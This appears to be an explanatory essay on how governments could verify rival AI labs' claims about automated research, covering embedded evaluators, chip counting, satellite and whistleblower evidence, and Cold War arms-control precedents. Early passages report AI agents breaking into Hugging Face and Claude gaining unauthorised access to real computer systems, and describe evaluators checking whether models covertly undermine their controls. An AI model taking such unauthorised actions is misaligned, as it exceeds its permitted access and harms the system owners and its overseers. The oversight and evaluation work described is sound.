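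With documents and interviews, an evaluator can start to examine how the laboratory uses its models. For a review of Anthropic in October 2025, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies shared their most capable internal models and non-public facts about how they used AI and how fast it was improving. Each company then approved which of those facts METR could publish. An evaluator with this access can catch contradictions but may not notice that a document is missing.

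An embedded evaluator can choose what to look at. To look for hidden human help, the evaluator could pick a recent project at random, read every instruction the agents received and ask the researchers about the odd ones. Job records would show how many chips the agents used. It would still be hard to tell whether the agents speed up progress, because insiders also struggle to separate the agents' contribution from that of new chips and staff.

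Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) bases its argument on an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The same argument applies to research agents, because they are most useful to their owners before any release.

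Even with full access, a small team of evaluators could read very few of a developer's transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described a search of roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million. Six people working full-time would need almost 13 years to read the flagged transcripts at one minute each. Anthropic had Claude read them. Outside evaluators would also need software to do the reading, preferably not the model under investigation.

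The same episode shows that preparing material for outside reviewers can also uncover incidents that a developer's own search did not. Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and had found three. It found a fourth while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may disclose that redactions were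 made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

The first results show how much a company can remove under a narrow right to redact. In its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement in interpreting that material, as well as its honesty.

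Donations fund METR, although AI companies give it model access and tokens. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months.

Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture is more commercial. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to fund them. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's goodwill, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a rival government would have reason to question its independence.

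### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. All four will study whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. None has the task of determining how far AI has automated OpenAI's research.

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
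- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, setting its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers computing costs and approves the staff. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but the safety committee of its board will receive the full report. Transluce can request more access and will publish any requests that OpenAI refuses. It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

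That last restriction would make the access useless in a dispute over a research agent, since the model in question would probably be internal. Apollo's terms pose a similar problem. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that people restart the agents every night and correct their plans, Apollo could report this only after finding it in the logs or getting OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal.

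In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

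### When an evaluator agrees but the evidence is inadequate

METR's October review of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows why a verifier should read more than an evaluator's verdict. The report argued that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. It divided this argument into eight claims, the first of which was that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities.

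Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They wrote under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments.

The outside evaluators' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

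A reader can consistently agree with a conclusion while rejecting the evidence offered for it. Suppose a company's methods would give a low-risk result 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so a reader who was 80% confident that the risk was low should be about 86% confident after seeing a low-risk result, and nearly all of that confidence comes from other evidence.

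METR had reached a similar verdict in May about Anthropic's February report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone. It was persuaded that the conclusion was right by its own tests and by the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one.

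A verifier should ask the evaluator how different the evidence would have looked if the claim were false. Reassurance that depends on limited capabilities also becomes outdated as models improve, and in a dispute over automated research, those capabilities are what the states disagree about.

### Auditors and government testers

Outside auditors should soon be more common in the United States. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Anthropic, which signed it, says companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible. If the agreements do fulfill it, a company can meet the pledge without letting anyone examine how far it has automated research.

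The US government has also tested models before release, through the institute that OpenAI worked with in 2025. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it publishes outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant".

If outside evaluators get access only when a developer plans a release, they could miss a research agent that the developer never intends to sell. A foreign government would learn little from their tests anyway, because it sees only what the developer publishes.

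### The case for embedded auditors

In their paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues propose that policymakers supervise leading AI companies through embedded auditors, rather than rely on the companies to invite evaluators in. Companies would also have to report how far they have automated research and how fast they are progressing. If governments learn of automation only from finished products, the feedback loop described earlier could leave them too little time to react. Chan and colleagues also want governments to develop verification tools before they need an international agreement.

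Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable personal ties would normally have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

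Anthropic has since given up its veto over the embedded team's reports, which partly addresses this concern. METR has also published findings that were fairly unwelcome to Anthropic. Brinsa reports that METR suggested Anthropic should have described its research speedup as roughly twofold instead of less than twofold. This is decent evidence of METR's independence, but a conclusion that would require Anthropic to stop valuable work would be a harder test.

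The objection that embedded evaluators lack authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but an AI company can remove its evaluators, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors. Legislation could give AI auditors powers similar to those of bank supervisors, and public funding would remove their dependence on companies and donors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building each assessment around specific claims that the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. This would suit a dispute over research agents, because "no person changed the agents' plan in October" is much easier to check than "our research is autonomous".

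### Whose evaluator would a rival believe?

An auditor with legal powers might satisfy Congress but not the Chinese government. METR belongs to California's cybersecurity task force and to a consortium run by an American standards agency. These links may reassure American readers, but a Chinese official could see them as evidence that METR serves American interests. American officials would have the same doubt about a Chinese institute.

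Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that an American laboratory has an automated research agent. An honest evaluator would report finding no agent 95% of the time if none existed, and 20% of the time if one did. Such a report should lower Beijing's estimate to about 17%. But if Beijing also thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington dictates the report and would always order a denial, its estimate should fall only to about 38%. Giving the evaluator more access would not resolve Beijing's suspicion that Washington dictates the report.

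**Inspectors from a rival state** would be the most credible to their own government. China and the United States both have researchers who could understand what they saw. But an inspector can memorise a training method that fits in one sentence, and searching inspectors as they leave won't detect it. Anthropic withheld evidence from the public because it feared helping competitors, so it is very unlikely to show the same evidence to Chinese scientists. The inspectors' government could also misreport what they found.

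**Joint teams** of experts from both sides would make misreporting harder, since all members would see the same evidence and sign the same record, including any disagreements. They would be as competent as rival inspectors but could leak as much information. They seem best suited to narrow tasks that require them to learn little about the laboratory's methods, such as supervising a live test or comparing the results of a rerun.

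A team from **neutral third states** would have less reason to steal secrets for either side. But few people outside the leading laboratories have trained the most advanced models, and many states depend on American technology or Chinese trade. The UK AI Security Institute has relevant experience, having tested Claude Mythos 5, but Britain is an American ally. Spies from both powers would also want the secrets a neutral team held. METR (2026) limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them by codenames. Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

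An international body could have a permanent staff, a budget that no single claimant controls, and publication rules that the host cannot change. It would have to compete with AI companies for experts, and member states might try to place spies on its staff. Its independence would depend on whether powerful members could block an inspection. Negotiating these arrangements could take years, while AI capabilities change within months.

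In the near term, a domestic evaluator and a joint team could divide the work. The domestic evaluator would examine the laboratory in depth and make a commitment to every document and log behind its conclusion. The joint team would then read a few of these, drawn at random, in a guarded room without taking copies. If the evaluator had relied on 200 items and misdescribed 20 of them, a draw of 20 would have about an 89% chance of including at least one misdescribed item, while exposing only a tenth of the claimant's evidence to the joint team.

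Each refusal to produce a drawn item would have to count as a failure, because otherwise the claimant could withdraw awkward items after the draw. Checking the drawn items would expose false descriptions only of evidence that the evaluator had cited. To find evidence the evaluator had left out, the joint team would need to choose some logs directly from the laboratory's records, and the claimant would have to accept the greater risk to its secrets.

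## Evidence gathered without the claimant's consent

If a claimant refuses every test and inspection, the verifier can still collect evidence without its cooperation. States call the methods for doing this national technical means, and they include satellites and intercepted communications. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five that apply to AI: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Apart from whistleblowers, these are much better at finding hardware than at showing what it does. They are therefore most useful for checking a state's denial that it runs research agents at scale, because doing so would require housing a large number of chips.

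### Finding the buildings

Large data centres are easy to see in satellite images. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts can identify cooling towers, rows of backup generators and electrical substations in images with half-metre resolution. The study compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with their owners' announcements and found inconsistencies. Satellite images can therefore help check claims about infrastructure, but they cannot show the number or type of chips in a building.

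Thermal images can show whether a site is running. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an image of a Texas campus, released by the company SatVu in January 2026, with heat visible at the cooling systems and transformers. The campus was mining bitcoin, but research agents would heat the same kind of equipment, so a thermal image may not show which of the two a site is running.

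In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a computing site can get before outsiders stop noticing it. They measure size in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site of 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. At 1,000 H100e, the coolers look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A site of 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, software that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one in the sample.

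Electricity records have a similar limit, because several hundred to over a thousand known data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, as do many smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines. The signal also weakens every year. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so after two years the work of a 10-megawatt site would need about 4 megawatts.

These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. To hide a data centre, a state could build it underground, pump its heat into a lake or put it inside a power plant. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that even 100,000 H100e could run under the sea, but only if demanding conditions were met. Underground sites would be much easier to maintain than undersea ones and easier to hide during construction, though they may be easier to detect once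 built. Satellites would not help to find chips in a secret room at a declared data centre or in plain sight among the declared chips, two possibilities that *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out.

Finding a data centre does not reveal who uses it. Epoch AI maps American data centres from permits, news reports and satellite images, and such records are fairly open in the United States. Yet it says that it may not know who uses a site even if its analysis of the site is perfect, and that obscure sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

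### Counting chips from the supply side

Instead of searching for buildings, a verifier can estimate how many chips a country has obtained and subtract those it can locate:

unexplained chips = legal imports + domestic production + smuggled chips − retired chips − located chips

The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed is a small example. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at its sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their combined computing power as equal to about 111,000 H100s, because most seem to be newer and faster than the H100. They may have gone to China, but Epoch AI says it is possible that none did.

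The legal and domestic figures for China in the table below come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and the smuggling figure comes from Epoch AI. The figures mostly cover chips acquired up to the end of 2025.

| Source of chips in China | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
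| Smuggling | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Total | 2.0 million | about 1.5–3.0 million |

The range for the total assumes that the three errors are independent. Smuggling contributes most of the uncertainty at the upper end. Epoch AI counted nearly 300,000 H100e in indictments and news reports, then had to guess what share of smuggling investigators detect. It assumed 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%. ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate of 452,000 was lower than Epoch AI's figure after this adjustment. ChinaTalk had raised the 2025 portion of its estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single scheme involving servers from the American company Supermicro.

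Trade records provide a partial check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but two countries' trade figures can also differ for legitimate reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

Suppose an intelligence agency has located 1.5 million H100e in China, a figure invented for this example, and few chips have broken down. About 500,000 would then be unexplained, but the true number could be anything from almost none to 1.5 million. Even if the agency located 2.0 million, which matches the central estimate, the error in that estimate means that up to another million could be missing from its count.

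An estimate based on demand does little to narrow this. In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated that China's known AI work needs at least 558,000 H100e. He assumed that 20% of the country's stock was working at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's supply-side total, which includes chips rented abroad, was also 2.8 million. This match depends on Corvino's 20% assumption, since 10% would give 5.6 million and 30% would give 1.9 million. He would also have counted a secret programme's chips as idle, in transit or in reserve.

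The table leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which ChinaTalk estimates at roughly one million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The White House has said that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was trained on Nvidia chips in Thailand. A verifier looking only for secret buildings in China could therefore miss research agents running in a foreign data centre under an ordinary customer's account. Rented chips are easier to investigate than secret buildings, because the cloud company has billing records and may answer to a friendlier government.

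### How large a hidden site could be

The chip count alone could miss a hidden site of over a million H100e, but the building would probably reveal it. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. By the earlier arithmetic, a site with 100,000 chips could run up to two million agents, yet it would hold only 5% of China's estimated chips, far too small a share for the chip count to reveal. Several sites below 10,000 H100e could hold as many chips in total and would be harder to detect, though splitting a large training run across them would slow it down.

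The type of chip also affects how easily a site can be detected. By ChinaTalk's conversion rates, providing 100,000 H100e would take about 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips or about 40,000 of Nvidia's B200s. The B200 site would be much smaller, but its chips would have to come through smugglers. If each smuggling operation had an independent 25% chance of discovery, a site supplied by one operation would have a 75% chance of escaping notice, and a site supplied by five would have about a 24% chance. A cautious government might accept the larger building in order to use domestic chips, which never cross a border.

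Discovery may also come too late. American prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of Supermicro servers went to China in April and May 2025, but the public learned of this from an indictment the following year. If a hidden site had, for illustration, a 5% chance of discovery each month, it would have a 66% chance of staying hidden for eight months and a 29% chance of staying hidden for two years. If automated research can turn a lead of months into one of years, a search that often takes more than a year would be of limited use.

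### People who know

Insiders can reveal what the chips are doing, which no photograph can. In Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, excluding many builders, suppliers and maintenance staff who might also notice something. If each of 287 people had a 0.5% chance per year of revealing a secret, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did so would be

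1 − 0.995²⁸⁷ ≈ 76%

With 30 people it would be only 14%. This is a particular problem for verifying research automation, because a laboratory that succeeds needs fewer researchers and so has fewer potential informants. A state could also choose those few for their loyalty and watch them closely. It would still need people to build and maintain the site, but an electrician may know only that the building uses a lot of power.

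Rewards might persuade more insiders to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme that pays whistleblowers who report financial violations 10–30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. A similar programme could work for an American regulator checking an American company, but it would be much harder to extend to a rival's laboratory, where telling a foreign government would probably count as espionage. Informants can also lie or exaggerate, especially for money, so a verifier would want documents or a second source.

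Published information is safer to collect. A laboratory that advertises for specialists in high-voltage power and liquid cooling may be staffing a new site. A laboratory may also attract attention when it stops publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. His inference worked because physicists normally published such results. IFP notes that AI companies now disclose very little, whereas OpenAI described GPT-3's design and data in detail in 2020. A verifier would therefore learn less from further silence, although the sudden disappearance of a whole team's work might still be worth investigating.

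### What released models reveal

When a claimant releases a model's weights, a verifier can run it privately, without time limits and without revealing the test questions. If the model can do research tasks unaided, the verifier has established the first of the four propositions about capability without the claimant's help.

Estimates of how far such models trail depend on what is measured. In August 2026 IFP put the lag of Chinese and open-weight models at around eight months, based on historical trends. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a slightly shorter lag in cybersecurity. On 3 December Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* used general benchmark scores to calculate that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Some of the difference may be real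 progress since the summer, but the choice of test probably matters at least as much.

The US government also tests Chinese models, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its September 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models trailed US models most in software engineering and cybersecurity. Those models are long out of date, but the result shows why a verifier interested in research agents should not rely on an average across all skills.

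All these comparisons use models that outsiders can obtain, whereas a research agent may never leave the laboratory. The gap between the two countries' best models, in months, is

actual gap = released gap + A − C

where A is how far American laboratories' internal models are ahead of their public ones, and C is the same for Chinese laboratories. With a released gap of three months, A = 4 and C = 1 give an American lead of six months. If C were 8, China would be a month ahead. Neither A nor C is public. A government that wanted to hide its progress could also delay a release or publish a weaker version, so released models set a minimum for what a claimant has but no maximum.

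A strong release does not show how the laboratory made it. IFP reports that Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and cites an industry estimate that stopping it could add about seven months to the American lead. If that is roughly right, a Chinese model could improve quickly through distillation, with little contribution from research agents.

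### Whether secret automation would show

A laboratory that had automated its research might release better models sooner, or get more from the same staff and chips. But Baker and colleagues warn that the wider effects could be delayed if the laboratory used its AI only internally, and that outsiders may struggle to tell a breakthrough by AI from ordinary progress. For example, Epoch AI's public benchmarks had shown no speed-up at Anthropic by August 2026, but METR later found one in the company's internal data, using a different method. Anthropic was not trying to hide its progress, and it was one of the most closely watched companies in the world.

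Unusual gains in efficiency would be the most suggestive sign, since automated researchers should find better methods. A verifier could estimate these gains by dividing the growth in a laboratory's effective compute (the compute it would have needed to get this year's results with last year's methods) by the growth in the compute it actually used. If effective compute grew 30-fold in a year and actual compute appeared to grow threefold, the verifier would estimate that methods improved tenfold. But if the laboratory had secretly used more compute, so that actual growth was sixfold, methods improved only fivefold.

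It is also unclear what counts as unusual. The earlier example of a fixed compute limit assumed that methods improve threefold a year, while IFP thinks the rate for training may be at least tenfold. A tenfold gain would look remarkable to someone who believed the first figure and ordinary to someone who believed the second. Other possible signs have innocent explanations too:

| Possible sign | Innocent explanations | What would help to tell them apart |
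|---|---|---|
| More frequent releases | Competition; a backlog of finished models | The size of each improvement, rather than the number of releases |
| Better models without more known chips | Distillation; rented or smuggled chips; ideas from published papers | Cloud and trade records; tests for copied outputs |
| Faster progress without more researchers | Contractors; staff moved from other projects; better tools that people still direct | Employment records; interviews with former staff |
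| Less computing power for customers | A large training run; weak demand; broken equipment | How long the change lasts; sales figures |
| Researchers stop publishing | Commercial secrecy; government rules | Whether rival laboratories went quiet at the same time |

Several of these signs together would be more persuasive than one, but a single cause can produce more than one of them, so a verifier who treated them as independent would become too confident. For example, a laboratory that secretly rented a large cluster might release better models more often, with no new staff and no visible new chips.

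### What IFP recommends

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an August 2026 report for IFP, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the NSA, CIA and FBI collect better evidence by targeting Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leaders, chip companies and the laboratories' computer systems. Specialists in human sources, intercepted communications and counterintelligence would work in one organisation with shared access to raw intelligence, and the agencies would hire private AI experts to help interpret it.

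Breaking into a laboratory's systems is the most promising of these ideas for a dispute over automated research, because internal logs could show who instructed the agents and how much computing power they used. The other methods in this section can only suggest these facts. Intrusion is also the most provocative method, because a laboratory that discovered it could not easily tell whether the spies wanted evidence or the model weights, and might respond by cutting itself off further.

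Fist and colleagues separately recommend that intelligence agencies track where rivals keep large numbers of chips and how they use them, much as the agencies already track nuclear material. They expect this to matter most if governments need an agreement before better verification technology is ready. They also want the Commerce Department to keep a registry of who buys American chips. That would reduce uncertainty about future smuggling, but it would not find chips that have already disappeared or count those China makes itself.

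The same report recommends that American agencies and companies work together to mislead foreign industrial spies. If they did, a Chinese verifier would have to consider whether any document stolen from an American laboratory had been planted, including one showing that the laboratory had no automated research agent.

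## What arms control verification has achieved, and where it failed

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other, and officials on each side expected the other to cheat on arms control agreements. Both governments still found ways to verify some of these agreements to their satisfaction. Several of these methods are relevant to parts of the AI problem, although none was designed to verify an ability to do research.

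### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They did not ratify it until 1990, mainly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. Seismologists can estimate the size of a distant test from its tremors, but their strength also depends on the rock. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, a reading of 150 kilotons might come from a legal test of 75 kilotons or an illegal one of 300. Calibrating the method for the Soviet test site could reduce the error to a factor of about 1.3, and the range to 115–195 kilotons.

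The Reagan administration considered remote measurement too inaccurate and preferred CORRTEX, an American method that uses a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. American technicians would have to work at the Soviet test site to use CORRTEX.

The two sides broke the deadlock in 1988 by holding one test in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan, with scientists from both countries measuring each explosion on site (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Joint Verification Experiment*). On the day of the second test, the US said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The Americans were promoting their own method, but the experiment did help the two sides agree on procedures, and both ratified the treaty two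 years later.

The experiment tested measuring methods rather than anyone's compliance, which probably made it easier for both governments to accept. In an AI version, American and Chinese engineers could attach their own power meters and network taps to a neutral cluster, run a publicly available model on it and compare their readings. They would learn how large the measurement errors are without either side having to expose a secret model. The engineers would also get to know each other. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought meeting the American physicists had mattered more than developing the monitoring procedures.

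### Watching a factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify compliance, because the missiles' mobile launchers could move at night. According to DTRA, the American agency that carried out the inspections, each side could station up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one of the other's former missile plants. The Americans watched the gate at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets watched a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

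Votkinsk still made a larger missile that the treaty allowed. The Americans therefore installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine that imaged missiles in their rail cars as they left. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* reports that Soviet officials worried about how the X-rays would affect the solid fuel and which design details they would reveal. According to a history of the inspections on the Federation of American Scientists' website, the two sides agreed on technical and operational changes that addressed these concerns and kept CargoScan effective. The treaty had created a permanent commission in Geneva to handle such disputes. An AI agreement would need a similar body, because arguments about taps and meters would be just as technical.

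The monitoring worked because a missile has to leave the factory to be useful. A research agent can do all its work inside the data centre, so watching what leaves would reveal little about it. Gate monitoring also covers only the gates both sides have agreed to watch. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019. The monitoring at Votkinsk had ended in 2001, but inspectors there would have missed the missile anyway because a different manufacturer had developed it.

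### Sharing the data from missile tests

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration to the ground. Foreign listening stations can record these signals, known as telemetry, and analysts can use them to work out how heavy a payload the missile can carry. In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union encrypted much of its telemetry, and American officials complained that this hid possible violations. START, the strategic arms treaty signed in 1991, banned encryption in most cases. It also required each side to hand over its telemetry recordings, with the information needed to interpret them.

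Each side could compare the other's recordings with the signals its own antennas had picked up, so a forger would have had to produce recordings that matched signals the rival already had. The network taps proposed for AI would give a verifier the same kind of independent record.

Telemetry shows how a missile performs rather than how to build one. A research agent's log contains the research itself, including the ideas that failed, so no state would hand over complete logs on the terms that START set for telemetry.

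### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

An inspector who measures a warhead's radiation in enough detail to confirm that it is real also learns a lot about its design. Since the 1990s, engineers have tried to solve this with information barriers. The detector and its computer sit in a sealed box, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light. The light might show, for example, whether the object contains at least an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium. The host worries that the box will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that someone has rigged the green light. No treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that a warhead is real.

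In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method in which the inspector never receives the secret measurements. It compares the warhead in question with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through each object onto a set of detectors that count the neutrons that get through. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every total to the same number:

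starting count + neutrons that pass through = agreed total

Suppose that at one point a genuine warhead lets through 300 neutrons. The host preloads the detector there with a count of 700, so the inspector sees a total of about 1,000. A fake that lets through 400 neutrons would give 1,100. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about 32 (its square root), so the inspector would probably notice the difference. If the warhead is genuine, the total is about 1,000 at every point, so the inspector learns nothing about its design.

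A dishonest host could choose starting counts that disguise a fake warhead. The protocol prevents this by having the host prepare one set of detectors for the template and another for the warhead, then letting the inspector decide at random which set goes behind which object. A set prepared to hide a fake would end up behind the wrong object half the time, so after five independent rounds the host would have about a 3% chance of escaping detection.

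Glaser, Goldston and colleagues demonstrated the approach in 2016 on aluminium and steel cubes rather than warheads. The method can show only that two objects match, so the inspector still needs a warhead known to be genuine as a template, perhaps one picked at random from a deployed missile. The AI equivalent is showing that a research cluster runs the model that passed a live test. Matching is easier for AI models because a hash identifies a file exactly, whereas two genuine warheads may differ slightly.

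### Judging whether a declaration is complete

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It did not reveal this until March 1993, and by then it had destroyed many of the programme's documents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to judge whether the country had declared all its highly enriched uranium. Enrichment increases the share of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, so the inspectors could check the quantities with a simple balance:

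uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

The balance is sensitive to small errors. If a plant has produced 300 tonnes of waste, an error of 0.02 percentage points in the waste's uranium-235 content would change the uranium-235 total by 60 kilograms, about as much as one of South Africa's bombs needed. The inspectors worked through years of operating records, interviewed staff and visited any site they had a reason to see. They found no sign that the declaration was incomplete. Other governments largely accepted this finding, though it was not proof, because South Africa had cooperated and nothing contradicted its account.

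A verifier who reconciles a laboratory's chip-hours has a similar problem, because utilisation is uncertain. Even a complete count would be less conclusive for software than for uranium. If inspectors account for all of a country's uranium, it has none left for a hidden bomb, but a laboratory could account for every chip and still have a copy of its research agent on a hidden disk.

Verification in Iraq had more mixed results. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre but did not discover the secret weapons programme, part of which operated at the same complex. After the war, a UN commission called UNSCOM had much wider powers. It found that Iraq had imported almost 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. This was far more than Iraqi hospitals could use. Iraq could not account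 for about 17 tonnes, and in July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents for weapons.

Iraq revealed more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) credits the defection with exposing the hidden programmes, but the earlier admission suggests that accounting for supplies had also worked. It worked partly because 17 tonnes of growth medium has few innocent uses, far fewer than chips have.

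The inspections largely disarmed Iraq, but they did not convince the United States of this. Most disputes over access concerned Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed these inspections to protect him, rather than to keep Iran unsure whether Iraq still had weapons. He had good reason to fear inspectors, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

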